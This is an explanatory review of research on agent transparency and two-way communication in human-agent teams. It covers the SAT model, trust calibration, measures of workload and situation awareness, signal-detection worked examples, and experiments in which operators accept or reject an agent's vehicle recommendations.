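# Agent transparency and two-way communication in human-agent teams: effects on operator trust and performance

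## Operators, agents and how their joint work is measured

Agent transparency is the degree to which a software agent or robot makes its actions, reasons, forecasts and limits visible to the person who works with it. In two-way communication, the person also gives the agent information, such as goals or preferences. Both subjects belong mainly to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They have become more important as people have come to supervise systems that plan and act with some independence. Much of the research has a military purpose. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, just over half of them from military settings. The rest concerned cars, civil defence, civil aviation, nuclear control rooms and robotics.

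*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a later experiment whose task illustrates the work. In each mission, a participant at a monitor chooses one of two unmanned vehicles to search an area. The vehicles may travel by land, sea or air. The better choice depends on how long each vehicle will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it will burn, with each factor weighted by a given percentage. Rain and other local conditions change a vehicle's figures only if they lie on its path. An agent named the Recommender does the same calculation and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The participant then has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B.

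The Recommender was wrong in 25 of every 100 missions because it either left out a condition on the route or added the wrong amount for one. The experimenters told the 131 undergraduate participants that its advice was only reasonably reliable. Each participant completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one, whose bar charts showed the conditions the Recommender had counted and the amount it had added or subtracted for each. If it had left out rain, for example, the chart had no rain symbol, which an attentive participant could notice. In a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the calculation contained an error that did not change the choice, so participants had to judge whether an error mattered as well as find it.

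An operator advised by an agent can fail by accepting bad advice, which researchers call misuse or over-reliance, or by rejecting good advice, which they call disuse.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) argued that as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. Endsley called this problem the automation conundrum.

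Part of the explanation is that people look at information when they expect looking to be worth the effort, according to the theories of monitoring on which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* draws. Checking the Recommender finds an error about one time in four, but checking an agent that errs once in a thousand missions will find nothing for weeks. Because an operator who stops checking such an agent is responding sensibly to experience, simply telling operators to stay vigilant is a weak remedy.

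*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both too much and too little trust. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered, so reducing trust does not always help.

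The problem is more pressing because the military aims to have a single operator supervise several unmanned vehicles, as Bhaskara (2017) describes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department. The vehicles have different capabilities and plans change during the mission, which places heavy demands on the operator's attention. Bhaskara warns of lost awareness, over-reliance and the decay of manual skill. In the press release for Endsley's 2017 paper, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), Endsley concluded that the conundrum will continue to undermine safety and performance as long as success still requires people to oversee and intervene.

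Transparency might ease the conundrum without making the agent less capable. If the operator can see at a glance what the agent has taken into account, each check takes less effort, and checking may remain worthwhile even when errors are rare. The Recommender task tests this idea only in part, because its errors are frequent. A participant who meets an error every fourth mission has more reason to stay alert than the supervisor of a nearly perfect autopilot. The experimenters needed enough errors to analyse, and they chose 75% reliability because people tend to rely on automation once it is right more than about 70% of the time.

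### The basic terms

Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that researchers use "automation" and "agent" almost interchangeably. Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An agent does these things with some independence and towards a goal. Bhaskara lists four characteristics of an agent: it can work for long periods without human intervention, communicate with people or other agents, perceive and react to its environment, and act in anticipation of later events. Agents range in complexity from a thermostat to a robot that learns. The Recommender is a modest example because it proposes a vehicle but never sends one. The operator is the person who directs, supervises or works alongside the agent, and usually makes the final decision.

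"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. Someone who controls a distant robot may want not to notice the technology in between. With fast connections, good feedback and an immersive display, they can handle the remote object as if they were there. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this "seeing through" the automation. "Seeing into" the automation requires the machine to be noticeable, so that the operator can follow what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Research on supervising agents uses this second meaning.

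Even in this sense, writers disagree about whether transparency is a state of the operator or a property of the display. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention, while van de Merwe and colleagues treat it as a principle of interface design. The design definition suits experiments better because an experimenter can add a chart to a screen but cannot make anyone read it. The experiment should then test whether the chart improves awareness. About half of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used displays based on the SAT model (Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency), which sorts the information about an agent into three levels.

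This model borrows the term "situation awareness", which Endsley defines as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting how they will develop in the near future. In the vehicle task, an operator might perceive a rain symbol on the blue vehicle's route, comprehend that rain cancels the vehicle's fuel advantage, and project that the purple vehicle will arrive with more fuel left. The operator also needs to be aware of the agent, for example that the Recommender has left out the rain. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, and describes awareness of the AI system as critical to overseeing it.

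Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator can give. More transparency could raise workload by giving the operator more to read, or lower it by leaving less to work out and remember. Workload and situation awareness are related but distinct, so an experimenter interested in both has to measure both. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles.

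Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's advice or leaving the task to it. In their model, beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the agent, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence and workload also affect the decision. An overloaded operator may well accept advice they do not much trust because they have no time to check it.

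Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short distrust. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It should also be specific, so that an operator can trust one function of the system and doubt another.

These additions matter because trust can be perfectly calibrated on average and still not help an operator find the 25 bad recommendations. This happens when the operator gives the Recommender the same trust in every mission, exactly as much as a 75% reliable adviser deserves. To find the bad recommendations, the operator's trust has to be high when the chart includes every condition on the route and low when one is missing.

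### What the common measures capture and miss

Experimenters usually measure trust by questionnaire. In the Recommender experiment, participants rated six statements on a five-point scale after each block of 100 missions. Because each score covers the whole block, it can show whether people felt better about the agent with the fuller display, but not whether they trusted the agent less in the missions where it was wrong. The National Academies committee found that methods for measuring trust in AI systems were multiplying although their reliability and validity had not yet been determined. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that surveys developed for trust in people or in ordinary automation may not capture what is particular to teams of people and autonomous agents.

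The alternative is to observe what operators do. Reliance behaviour is useful to measure because it determines the outcome of the mission, whatever the operator feels. But it is also ambiguous, because a participant who works out the best vehicle alone and happens to agree with the Recommender has accepted the advice without relying on it. Some experimenters therefore also record whether operators verify the advice or explore alternatives before they answer.

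Average response time depends on which responses are counted, so it is less objective than it looks. The Recommender experiment counted only correct decisions. This is reasonable, since a fast wrong answer is no achievement, but it leaves out participants' hasty acceptance of bad advice. It also leaves out the slowest cases, because the experimenters recorded an incorrect response whenever a participant ran out of time. The average can also shift when the mix of decisions changes. If accepting good advice takes 10 seconds and rejecting bad advice takes 20, an operator who correctly accepts 60 recommendations and correctly rejects 15 averages 12 seconds. If they correctly accept 69 and still reject 15, the average falls to 11.8 seconds, although no single decision has become faster. This distortion is small, but transparency effects can be small too. For operators who supervise an agent at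 work, the time they need to recover control after it fails is often a more useful measure.

Workload is usually measured with a rating scale. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has operators rate several kinds of demand, including mental and physical demand, normally after a task is over. The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) is much quicker. Participants in the Recommender experiment gave a single rating from 1 to 10 within five seconds of each mission, which allowed the experimenters to compare individual missions. However, a single rating cannot separate the effort of reading from the effort of deciding. The separate NASA-TLX ratings can also be hard to interpret. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study in which extra text on the screen mainly raised ratings of physical demand, perhaps because participants counted reading as physical work.

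Eye tracking avoids self-report by using cameras to record where operators look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Researchers often take longer fixations as a sign of more mental processing. But a long look at a chart may mean that the operator is confused by it or is using it well, and the two cannot be told apart from the recording alone. Ratings and eye tracking are best interpreted together, alongside the accuracy of the decisions.

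Situation awareness is the hardest of these to measure, because people who lack it generally do not know what they have missed. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, asks the operator about the situation and scores the answers for accuracy. In the vehicle task, the experimenter might ask which conditions lie on the blue route, or which of them the Recommender has left out. *'Situation awareness' in midwifery practice*, a review of research in maternity care, discusses a study whose researchers asked all their questions after the simulation had ended. Answers given that late depend on memory as well as on awareness during the simulation.

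The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is convenient because operators rate their own awareness without being interrupted, but this also makes its results suspect. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention an experiment in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but made no difference to SART scores. They suggest that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than their actual awareness. If so, a display could score well on SART even if it made operators confident in a mistaken view of the situation.

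SAGAT has stronger evidence behind it overall. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews covering 38 tools, found the strongest evidence of validity for techniques that probe operators with questions, and for SAGAT in particular. These techniques also drew the most criticism for their usability. That criticism is understandable, because nobody can freeze a real aircraft or a working power plant to ask the operator questions.

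### Telling good advice from bad: a worked example

None of these measures shows whether the operator accepts the right recommendations and rejects the wrong ones. For this, researchers borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty. They start from two rates. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. Its complement, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, is the correct-rejection rate. The two quantities are then

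d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell) curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.4) is −0.253. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for an operator who accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, measures the operator's general leaning towards agreeing or disagreeing with advice, and is negative when the operator leans towards agreeing.

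A hypothetical operator completes 100 missions with little transparency and another 100 with more, and the agent is right 75 times in each set.

| | Little transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Right advice rejected (of 75) | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 84 |
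| d′ | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.58 |

With little transparency, the hit rate is 60/75, or 0.8, and the false-acceptance rate is 10/25, or 0.4. So d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, about 1.10, and c is −½(0.842 − 0.253), about −0.29. With more transparency, the hit rate rises to 0.92, whose z is 1.405, and the false-acceptance rate stays at 0.4, so d′ is about 1.66 and c is about −0.58.

With the extra information, correct decisions rise from 75 to 84 and sensitivity (d′) improves by half. The whole gain comes from the operator rejecting good advice less often. The operator accepts 10 bad recommendations in both conditions, so this result gives no evidence that transparency protects against the agent's failures. A reader could not tell this from d′ or the number of correct decisions.

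The leaning towards agreement (c) doubles even though the operator treats bad advice exactly as before, because c is measured from a midpoint that has moved. The model behind d′ and c assumes that each recommendation seems right to the operator to some degree, and that they accept it if it seems right enough. Good advice seems more right on average than bad advice, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. c is the position of the operator's threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Here, transparency makes good advice look better and leaves bad advice looking as it did, so the midpoint moves up while the threshold stays put, and c becomes more negative. The operator has not become more careless with bad advice, but has not used their sharper judgement to demand more of the agent either.

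With the same d′ of 1.66 and a threshold that kept c at −0.29, operators would have accepted about 65 good recommendations and between 7 and 8 bad ones. They would have made about 83 correct decisions instead of 84, but caught two or three more agent errors. The stricter operator does better overall if accepting bad advice does more than about one and a half times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

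A negative c, which means leaning towards agreement, makes sense when an agent is right three times out of four. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and p is the share of advice that is right, the c that produces the most correct decisions is ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′. For the operator with more transparency this is about −0.66, close to their actual −0.58. For the operator with little transparency it is about −1.00, so by this standard they were too sceptical. Agreeing more would have brought them to about 79 correct decisions, but would also have let through about 17 agent errors instead of 10. An operator who accepted everything would make 75 correct decisions, the same total as the operator with little transparency, but would catch no errors instead of 15. Studies of safety-critical work should therefore report the correct-rejection rate separately.

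That rate is the least certain number in the table because it is based on 25 missions, while the hit rate is based on 75. In the condition with little transparency, one more rejection of bad advice would raise d′ by about 0.10, twice as much as one more acceptance of good advice. Rates of 0 and 1 are also a problem because z has no finite value for them. In the Recommender experiment, the researchers replaced a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of missions of that kind, and adjusted rates of 0 similarly. This correction is common, but it can distort d′ when the two kinds of mission differ in number. An operator who accepts all 100 recommendations, and so cannot be telling good from bad, gets a d′ of about 0.42 instead of zero.

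These measurements become harder as agents improve. If an agent errs once in a thousand missions, about 90% of 100-mission blocks will contain no errors. Those blocks have no false-acceptance rate, so d′ cannot be calculated for them.

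## What an agent shows: actions, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty

The charts in the Recommender experiment showed how the agent had calculated its advice. An agent can also show its goal, the outcome it expects, how sure it is and how often it has been right. No screen can fit all of this, so designers need guidance on what to disclose. Bhaskara describes two sources of guidance: the SAT model, from the US Army Research Laboratory, and a list by Joseph Lyons, then at the US Air Force's research office. The SAT model draws on Lee and See's earlier account of why people trust machines.

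An invented example makes these accounts easier to compare. At 14:00 a drone leaves a depot with medical supplies for a clinic 40 km away, beyond a ridge. Its planned route runs through a valley. It flies one kilometre a minute and uses 1% of its battery per kilometre. The clinic has no charger, so the drone must arrive with enough charge to fly home. At 14:18 it proposes leaving the valley and flying round the east end of the ridge. The operator, who is supervising several other drones, can accept the detour or keep it on the planned route.

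### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation into three kinds. Purpose is what the designers built the automation to do. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation. Performance is what it does and how well, now and in the past. The drone's purpose might be to carry supplies over open country, its process to compare routes by distance, wind and battery use, and its performance 190 successful deliveries out of 200.

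People seem to separate the three. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants rated their trust in a pasteurisation system on a separate scale for each kind. Changes in how well the system performed affected the performance rating most, while a fault affected the process rating most.

Each kind of information also helps the operator infer the others. An operator who knows how the drone compares routes can estimate how it will do in unfamiliar terrain, while one who knows only its delivery record may not realise that all 200 flights crossed flat ground. Lee and See argue that trust is more stable when it has several bases rather than one.

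They advise designers to show the automation's past performance and to present intermediate results of its calculations in a form operators can follow. They also suggest using simpler algorithms, though they acknowledge that these may perform worse. They aim for calibrated trust, so a display succeeds if it leads operators to doubt an unreliable drone.

This account is less helpful for deciding what to show on the screen at 14:18. The drone's purpose rarely changes and its record builds up slowly, but the operator has to judge one particular detour.

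### The SAT model, level by level

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (SAT; Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what an operator knows, to describe what a display provides. Level 1 of the SAT model supports perception by showing the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 supports comprehension by showing the agent's reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 supports projection by showing predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about these.

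The model also draws on the belief-desire-intention framework, which Rao and Georgeff developed to describe rational agents. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed itself to. The agent updates its beliefs when it receives new information, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. In the drone example, the belief is about the wind, the desires are to deliver on time and return safely, and the intention is to take the detour. Any of these can be wrong, so the operator has a reason to see each one.

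Chen and colleagues also adopted the terms purpose, process and performance, but changed some of their meanings. They place all three at level 1, where purpose is the agent's current goal and process includes its plan and progress. Lee and See used purpose to mean what the designers built the agent for, which has no obvious place in Chen and colleagues' model.

The drone's display might build up as follows, with each row keeping the text of the rows above it.

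| Display | Text added |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Delivering to clinic. 18 of 40 km flown. Battery 82%. Proposed: leave valley, fly round east end of ridge, 37 km to go. |
| Levels 1 and 2 | Valley wind 50 km/h; limit with this load 40 km/h. West end of ridge: restricted airspace. |
| Levels 1 to 3 | Arrival 14:55, 15 minutes late. Battery on arrival 45%; return flight needs 40%. |
| Levels 1 to 3, with uncertainty | Valley wind last reported 13:30; now between 35 and 60 km/h. Arrival between 14:50 and 15:05. Battery on arrival between 41% and 48%. |

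Level 1 shows what the agent is doing and what it proposes to do next. This could expose a wrong goal. For example, if the clinic moved to another village this morning, the operator can see that the drone is heading for the old site. It could also expose a failure to carry out the plan, such as the drone turning west after proposing to go east. But the operator can't judge from this information whether the detour is sensible.

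Level 2 gives the agent's reasons, which could expose a false belief or a constraint that no longer applies. Suppose the operator knows that the airspace to the west reopened at noon and that the western route is shorter, but the drone does not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which restates the SAT model and later extends it to two-way communication, describes a similar case. An agent plans around three constraints, and the operator knows from other sources that one of them does not matter. Without the agent's reasons, the operator may not realise that a better plan exists. A factor that the agent has left out is harder to spot because the operator has to notice its absence, as with the Recommender's missing rain symbol.

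At level 3, the drone forecasts what will happen if the operator accepts its plan. A 15-minute delay may carry little weight in the drone's planning algorithm but be serious for a patient. The battery forecast contains a mistake. The remaining 40% is enough to fly home through the valley, but the drone has just rejected that route because of the wind. Returning by the detour would mean flying 55 km and using 55% of the battery, so the drone would be stranded. To find this error, the operator has to compare the level 3 forecast with the level 2 reason.

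The example raises a doubt about Chen and colleagues' claim that the levels need not build on each other, and that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3). With only those two levels, the drone's 45% looks safely above the 40% it needs. Leaving out the reasons (level 2) saves time but can remove the only sign that a forecast is unsound. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested the claim. Experiments that add one level at a time cannot test it, because they never show levels 1 and 3 without level 2.

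The last row addresses the question "How much could these figures be wrong?" The wind report is 48 minutes old, and the wind may by now have fallen below the drone's limit. Showing the report's age could reveal that an agent is treating an old reading as current. The operator can ask someone in the valley about the wind before agreeing to a detour that may be unnecessary. The SAT model includes uncertainty in level 3, but experimenters often add it as a separate step, as the table does.

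### What a robot should tell people before and during a task

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, covers more than the decision at hand. He divides the information a robot should convey to people into four "models" and separately discusses what the robot should convey about its understanding of the person.

The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the general principles on which it acts. It brings back the sense of "purpose" that the SAT model dropped. If a robot can override a human order, Lyons wants the operator to know when and why it might do so. For example, the supply drone might land at once if its battery falls below 10%, whatever the operator commands. No row of the table mentions that rule, but the operator needs to know it before an emergency.

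The task model covers the robot's goal, its progress, its capabilities in the current conditions and its errors. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot that is hovering. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life would understand why, but one who believes that it is flying back to base would suspect a fault. The robot might also warn that its sensors detect life signs less reliably in mountains, so that the operator can send a human search party instead.

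The analytical model explains how the robot makes decisions in general. Lyons's example is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this and hears that someone has compromised the sensors can take more control of the navigation. Level 2 of the SAT model would give the reasons for one particular plan, whereas knowing the method lets the operator anticipate a bad plan before the robot proposes it.

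The environment model covers the robot's understanding of terrain, weather, threats and time limits. For example, a robot that climbs to avoid hostile fire should convey that its sensors work less well at the new height.

Lyons suggests that training can teach the agent's purpose and analytical method, so the display does not have to show all of this information. He warns that a crowded or unintuitive display may confuse people. This division makes sense because purpose and method change slowly, although a software update could make the training outdated. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) later proposed using such categories to create shared awareness among an autonomous system's designers, testers and users.

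Lyons urges caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who understand the robot deeply might perceive it and rely on it differently. A novice may need to see reasons on the screen that a trained operator already knows, so a display that helps student volunteers could slow professionals down without helping them.

### Three kinds of information about uncertainty

The drone's display shows uncertainty about the environment and its effects on the flight. The drone could instead show its confidence in its own advice, such as "70% confident that the detour is better", or its past reliability, such as "34 of the last 40 wind detours were necessary". People often call all three "uncertainty information", but each supports a different judgement.

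An agent can have high confidence in its advice even when it is very uncertain about the environment. If the valley wind is somewhere between 45 and 70 km/h, the range is wide, but every value in it exceeds the drone's limit of 40 km/h, so the drone can be very confident that it should leave the valley. It may also have an exact wind reading but little confidence in its choice between two detours, because they are almost equally good. The operator can use the wind range to see what to check, and the confidence figure to see how strongly the agent's own calculation favours the advice.

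An agent's stated confidence does not show whether its calculation is sound, because an agent that has overlooked a storm will calculate its confidence as if there were no storm. Past reliability is a more independent check because it is based on outcomes. If detours that a drone proposed with 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time, the operator should discount its confidence.

But a single reliability figure can mislead too. The 34 necessary detours might consist of 29 out of 30 over open country and 5 out of 10 in the mountains. At the ridge, 50% is more relevant than the overall 85%, although ten flights are weak evidence. Lyons recommends showing how reliability depends on the situation, as do Lee and See. Such records can also be hard to compile, because once the drone has taken a detour, nobody may ever find out whether it could have flown through the valley.

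Researchers have used the term "uncertainty" loosely in the experiments that Bhaskara reviews. One display for planning vehicle missions included the message "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which describes uncertainty about the environment. Another stated that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent assumed the missing man would be found quickly. This is more useful, because an operator can disagree with an assumption. In a convoy experiment, the agent added only the time at which it had received a report, such as a report of dense fog an hour earlier. The experimenters said that the time implied nothing about the agent's confidence or uncertainty but seemed to create ambiguity for the operator, who had to work out whether the fog might have cleared. None of these additions shows how likely the agent's advice is to be right.

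### Text, icons and graphs

Designers must also choose how to present the information. Text can state an assumption exactly, but it takes time to read. A map suits routes and no-fly zones. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, a proposed route appears as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it. Lines on a map are less useful for abstract constraints such as a vehicle's suitability for a mission. For these, Kilgore and Voshell proposed making the icons larger for vehicles that can arrive sooner and using opacity to show how well each vehicle fits the task. An operator could then quickly see why the agent had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

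They also proposed showing fuel as a grid of blocks, with colours for the amount each plan would use and a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. An operator could read the drone's battery level quickly this way, but the display could hide the mistake in the forecast, because a red line at 40% would look like a fixed property of the drone. Adding the words "return through valley needs 40%" would show the assumption behind the line.

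A single symbol can also hold too much information. De Visser and colleagues designed an icon that combined five levels of evidence about risk and trust. Chen and colleagues objected that users would have to memorise too many combinations, some of which looked nearly identical. Even simple visual codes can conflict between displays. Chen and colleagues list greater opacity as a way to show uncertainty, but the later display for a robotic supply carrier used semi-opaque blocks for less certain outcomes. An operator who moved between such systems could mistake uncertain information for certain information, or the reverse.

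Probabilities are hard to understand in any form. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, even though it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend ranges or graphics over single numbers but acknowledge that the evidence on how best to show uncertainty is unclear. In an air traffic study they describe, a graphic display of uncertainty worked better than the automation's probability estimate, but adding projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy further.

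The position of information on the screen also matters. Overlaying threat information on the main map places it beside the route it affects, but adds clutter. A separate window keeps the map clear, but the operator has to look back and forth. Menus that open on request save space, but the operator has to remember values after the menu closes. As a compromise, the display for the robotic supply carrier grouped icons for the robot's plan, motive and predicted outcome in one corner.

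The way information is presented can also influence an operator's trust, even when the presentation reveals nothing about the agent's ability. In studies that Lee and See review, more realistic images increased people's trust in an aid that pointed out targets, and pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. If operators accept an agent's advice more often when its reasons appear in a vivid graphic, the cause may be the graphic rather than the reasons. Lyons and Havig treated how to represent such information as an open question.

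### Why the same item can appear at different levels

The SAT levels classify information by what the operator learns from it, so one fact can belong to more than one level. A battery level of 82% describes the drone's state, which is level 1. If that charge is too low for a longer route, it is also a constraint, which is level 2. The predicted charge on arrival is a forecast, which is level 3. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. It can explain why the agent chose a plan and help the operator predict whether the plan will work.

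The boundary is just as unclear in the supply carrier's display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a level 1 version that included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. The experimenters added the main "motivator" behind its actions, such as saving time or resources, only at level 2. Another designer could reasonably classify both as reasons. Participants in the level 1 condition therefore already had something close to an explanation, which would make the effect of adding level 2 look smaller.

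Experiments also add different information under similar labels. Bhaskara compared five studies by teams led by Mercado, Selkowitz, Stowers and Wright, and relabelled their displays as low, medium, high or very high transparency. All five studies added the agent's reasons at the medium level, but they added different information above it.

| Study | Added at "high" | Added at "very high" |
|---|---|---|
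| Mercado: planning vehicle missions | Uncertainty | No such condition |
| Stowers: planning vehicle missions | Predicted success of each plan | Uncertainty |
| Selkowitz: monitoring the supply carrier | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |
| Wright (2015): routing soldiers on foot | Effect of each route on total resources | No such condition |
| Wright (2016): routing a convoy | Time of the agent's report | No such condition |

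"High transparency" can help in Mercado's study and have no effect in Wright's convoy study without contradiction, because the first tested uncertainty and the second tested a time stamp. The lowest-transparency conditions also differ. In Wright's 2015 study, even the plainest display coloured each stretch of route by the energy or time it would take. That would be a forecast under the SAT model, so participants started with information that other experimenters withheld until the third step.

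## Accepting or rejecting an agent's recommendation

Researchers have repeatedly used the vehicle-assignment task to test whether seeing more of an agent's workings helps an operator judge its advice. In each version, the agent offers a preferred plan and an alternative, the participant picks one, and the experimenter knows which is better. Participants who can see the agent's reasons usually accept more of its good advice. They also catch more of its mistakes in some experiments but not in others, and differences between the displays may explain part of this variation.

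### One mission, step by step

Participants in the Recommender experiment first learned to choose a vehicle without help. They watched a 20-minute presentation on the method and then practised it on 20 missions. The invented mission below shows what they had to do.

A blue aircraft and a purple boat can each reach the search area. The screen shows each vehicle's scores for time to destination, discoverability and fuel consumption, and a lower score is better on all three. A separate window shows the mission's weightings, which do not come from the agent. In this mission they are 80% for time and 10% for each of the others, so the participant only has to find out which vehicle is faster. Missions with weightings such as 45%, 45% and 10% are harder because the participant has to compare the vehicles on two capabilities.

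Blue scores 30 for time and purple scores 34, so blue looks better. The participant then checks the map, which has four symbols for environmental factors. Between one and three of them lie on a vehicle's path. Each symbol shows which capability the factor affects, in which direction and by how much. Rain on the blue route raises blue's time score by 8 to 38, so purple is the right choice.

The Recommender has meanwhile proposed one of the vehicles as Plan A. Whether its advice is right depends on how it treated the rain.

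| What the Recommender did | Blue's time bar in the fuller display | Plan A | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added 8 for rain | Rain symbol, 8 added, total 38 | Purple | Right |
| Missed the rain | No symbol, total 30 | Blue | Wrong |
| Added only 2 | Rain symbol, 2 added, total 32 | Blue | Wrong |
| Added only 6 | Rain symbol, 6 added, total 36 | Purple | Right, despite the error |

The sparse display shows a table with taller rows for the more important capabilities, but not the calculation. To judge the advice, participants have to work out the answer themselves and compare it with Plan A. The fuller display adds the bars, puts a green border around the better vehicle's bar for each capability, and labels the vehicles "better" or "poorer" in the table.

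A careful participant can use the fuller display to check the agent by finding the relevant symbols on the map and confirming that each one appears above the right bar with the right number. They also have to recognise errors that do not matter, like the one in the last row.

A hurried participant can instead check which bar is shorter, see that the green border also points to Plan A, and accept the recommendation. This works when the recommendation is right. But if the Recommender's calculation leaves out the rain, the bar, the border and the label all point to the wrong plan, because they come from that same calculation. The rain appears only on the map and in the list of alerts.

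### Adding reasons, then uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier version of the task, in which participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Before each mission, participants kept track of the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. The agent then recommended a first- and a second-choice plan, which participants compared on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block.

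Every participant worked with three displays based on the SAT levels. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a disc whose wedges represented the factors behind its recommendation. The third also showed what the agent was unsure about by making a wedge or a vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text.

Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the first, from which the first row below follows by subtraction.

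| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

In a block of eight missions, participants made on average about five and a half correct decisions when the agent gave only its plan, just over six when it added reasons, and nearly seven when it also gave uncertainty information. The reasons helped participants both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Adding uncertainty information did not significantly change how often they accepted good advice, but they rejected 14 percentage points more of the bad advice. Bhaskara concludes that it was the uncertainty information that encouraged participants to question the agent. The rejection rates are less precise than the acceptance rates because each participant received only three wrong recommendations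 per block.

Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. This probably made errors easier to catch, because participants who read the agent's reasons learned true facts about the plans, which could count against the agent's first choice. The Recommender's charts were less helpful for catching errors because they contained the mistake that had produced the bad advice.

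Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not report a higher workload. They trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the barest. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because that information was always accurate.

According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the fullest display added the agent's projections together with their uncertainty, so either could have helped participants reject bad advice. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) followed up with a similar base-defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. Their three displays, as described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, showed reasons, reasons with projections, and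 both with uncertainty. Participants performed best with the third, which suggests that uncertainty is useful in its own right.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Stowers and colleagues' abstract describes the displays differently, as showing basic information, then reasons, then reasons with uncertainty. If that description is complete, the experiment did not separate uncertainty from projections. An early report of the work does little to resolve this. According to Bhaskara, it showed that acceptance of good advice was highest when the display included uncertainty, but it gave no statistics to show whether the difference was reliable.

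In both descriptions, participants decided more slowly with the fuller displays, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues describe this as a small loss of efficiency. Some later papers contradict this finding. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, for example, lists the experiment among those in which transparency did not slow decisions.

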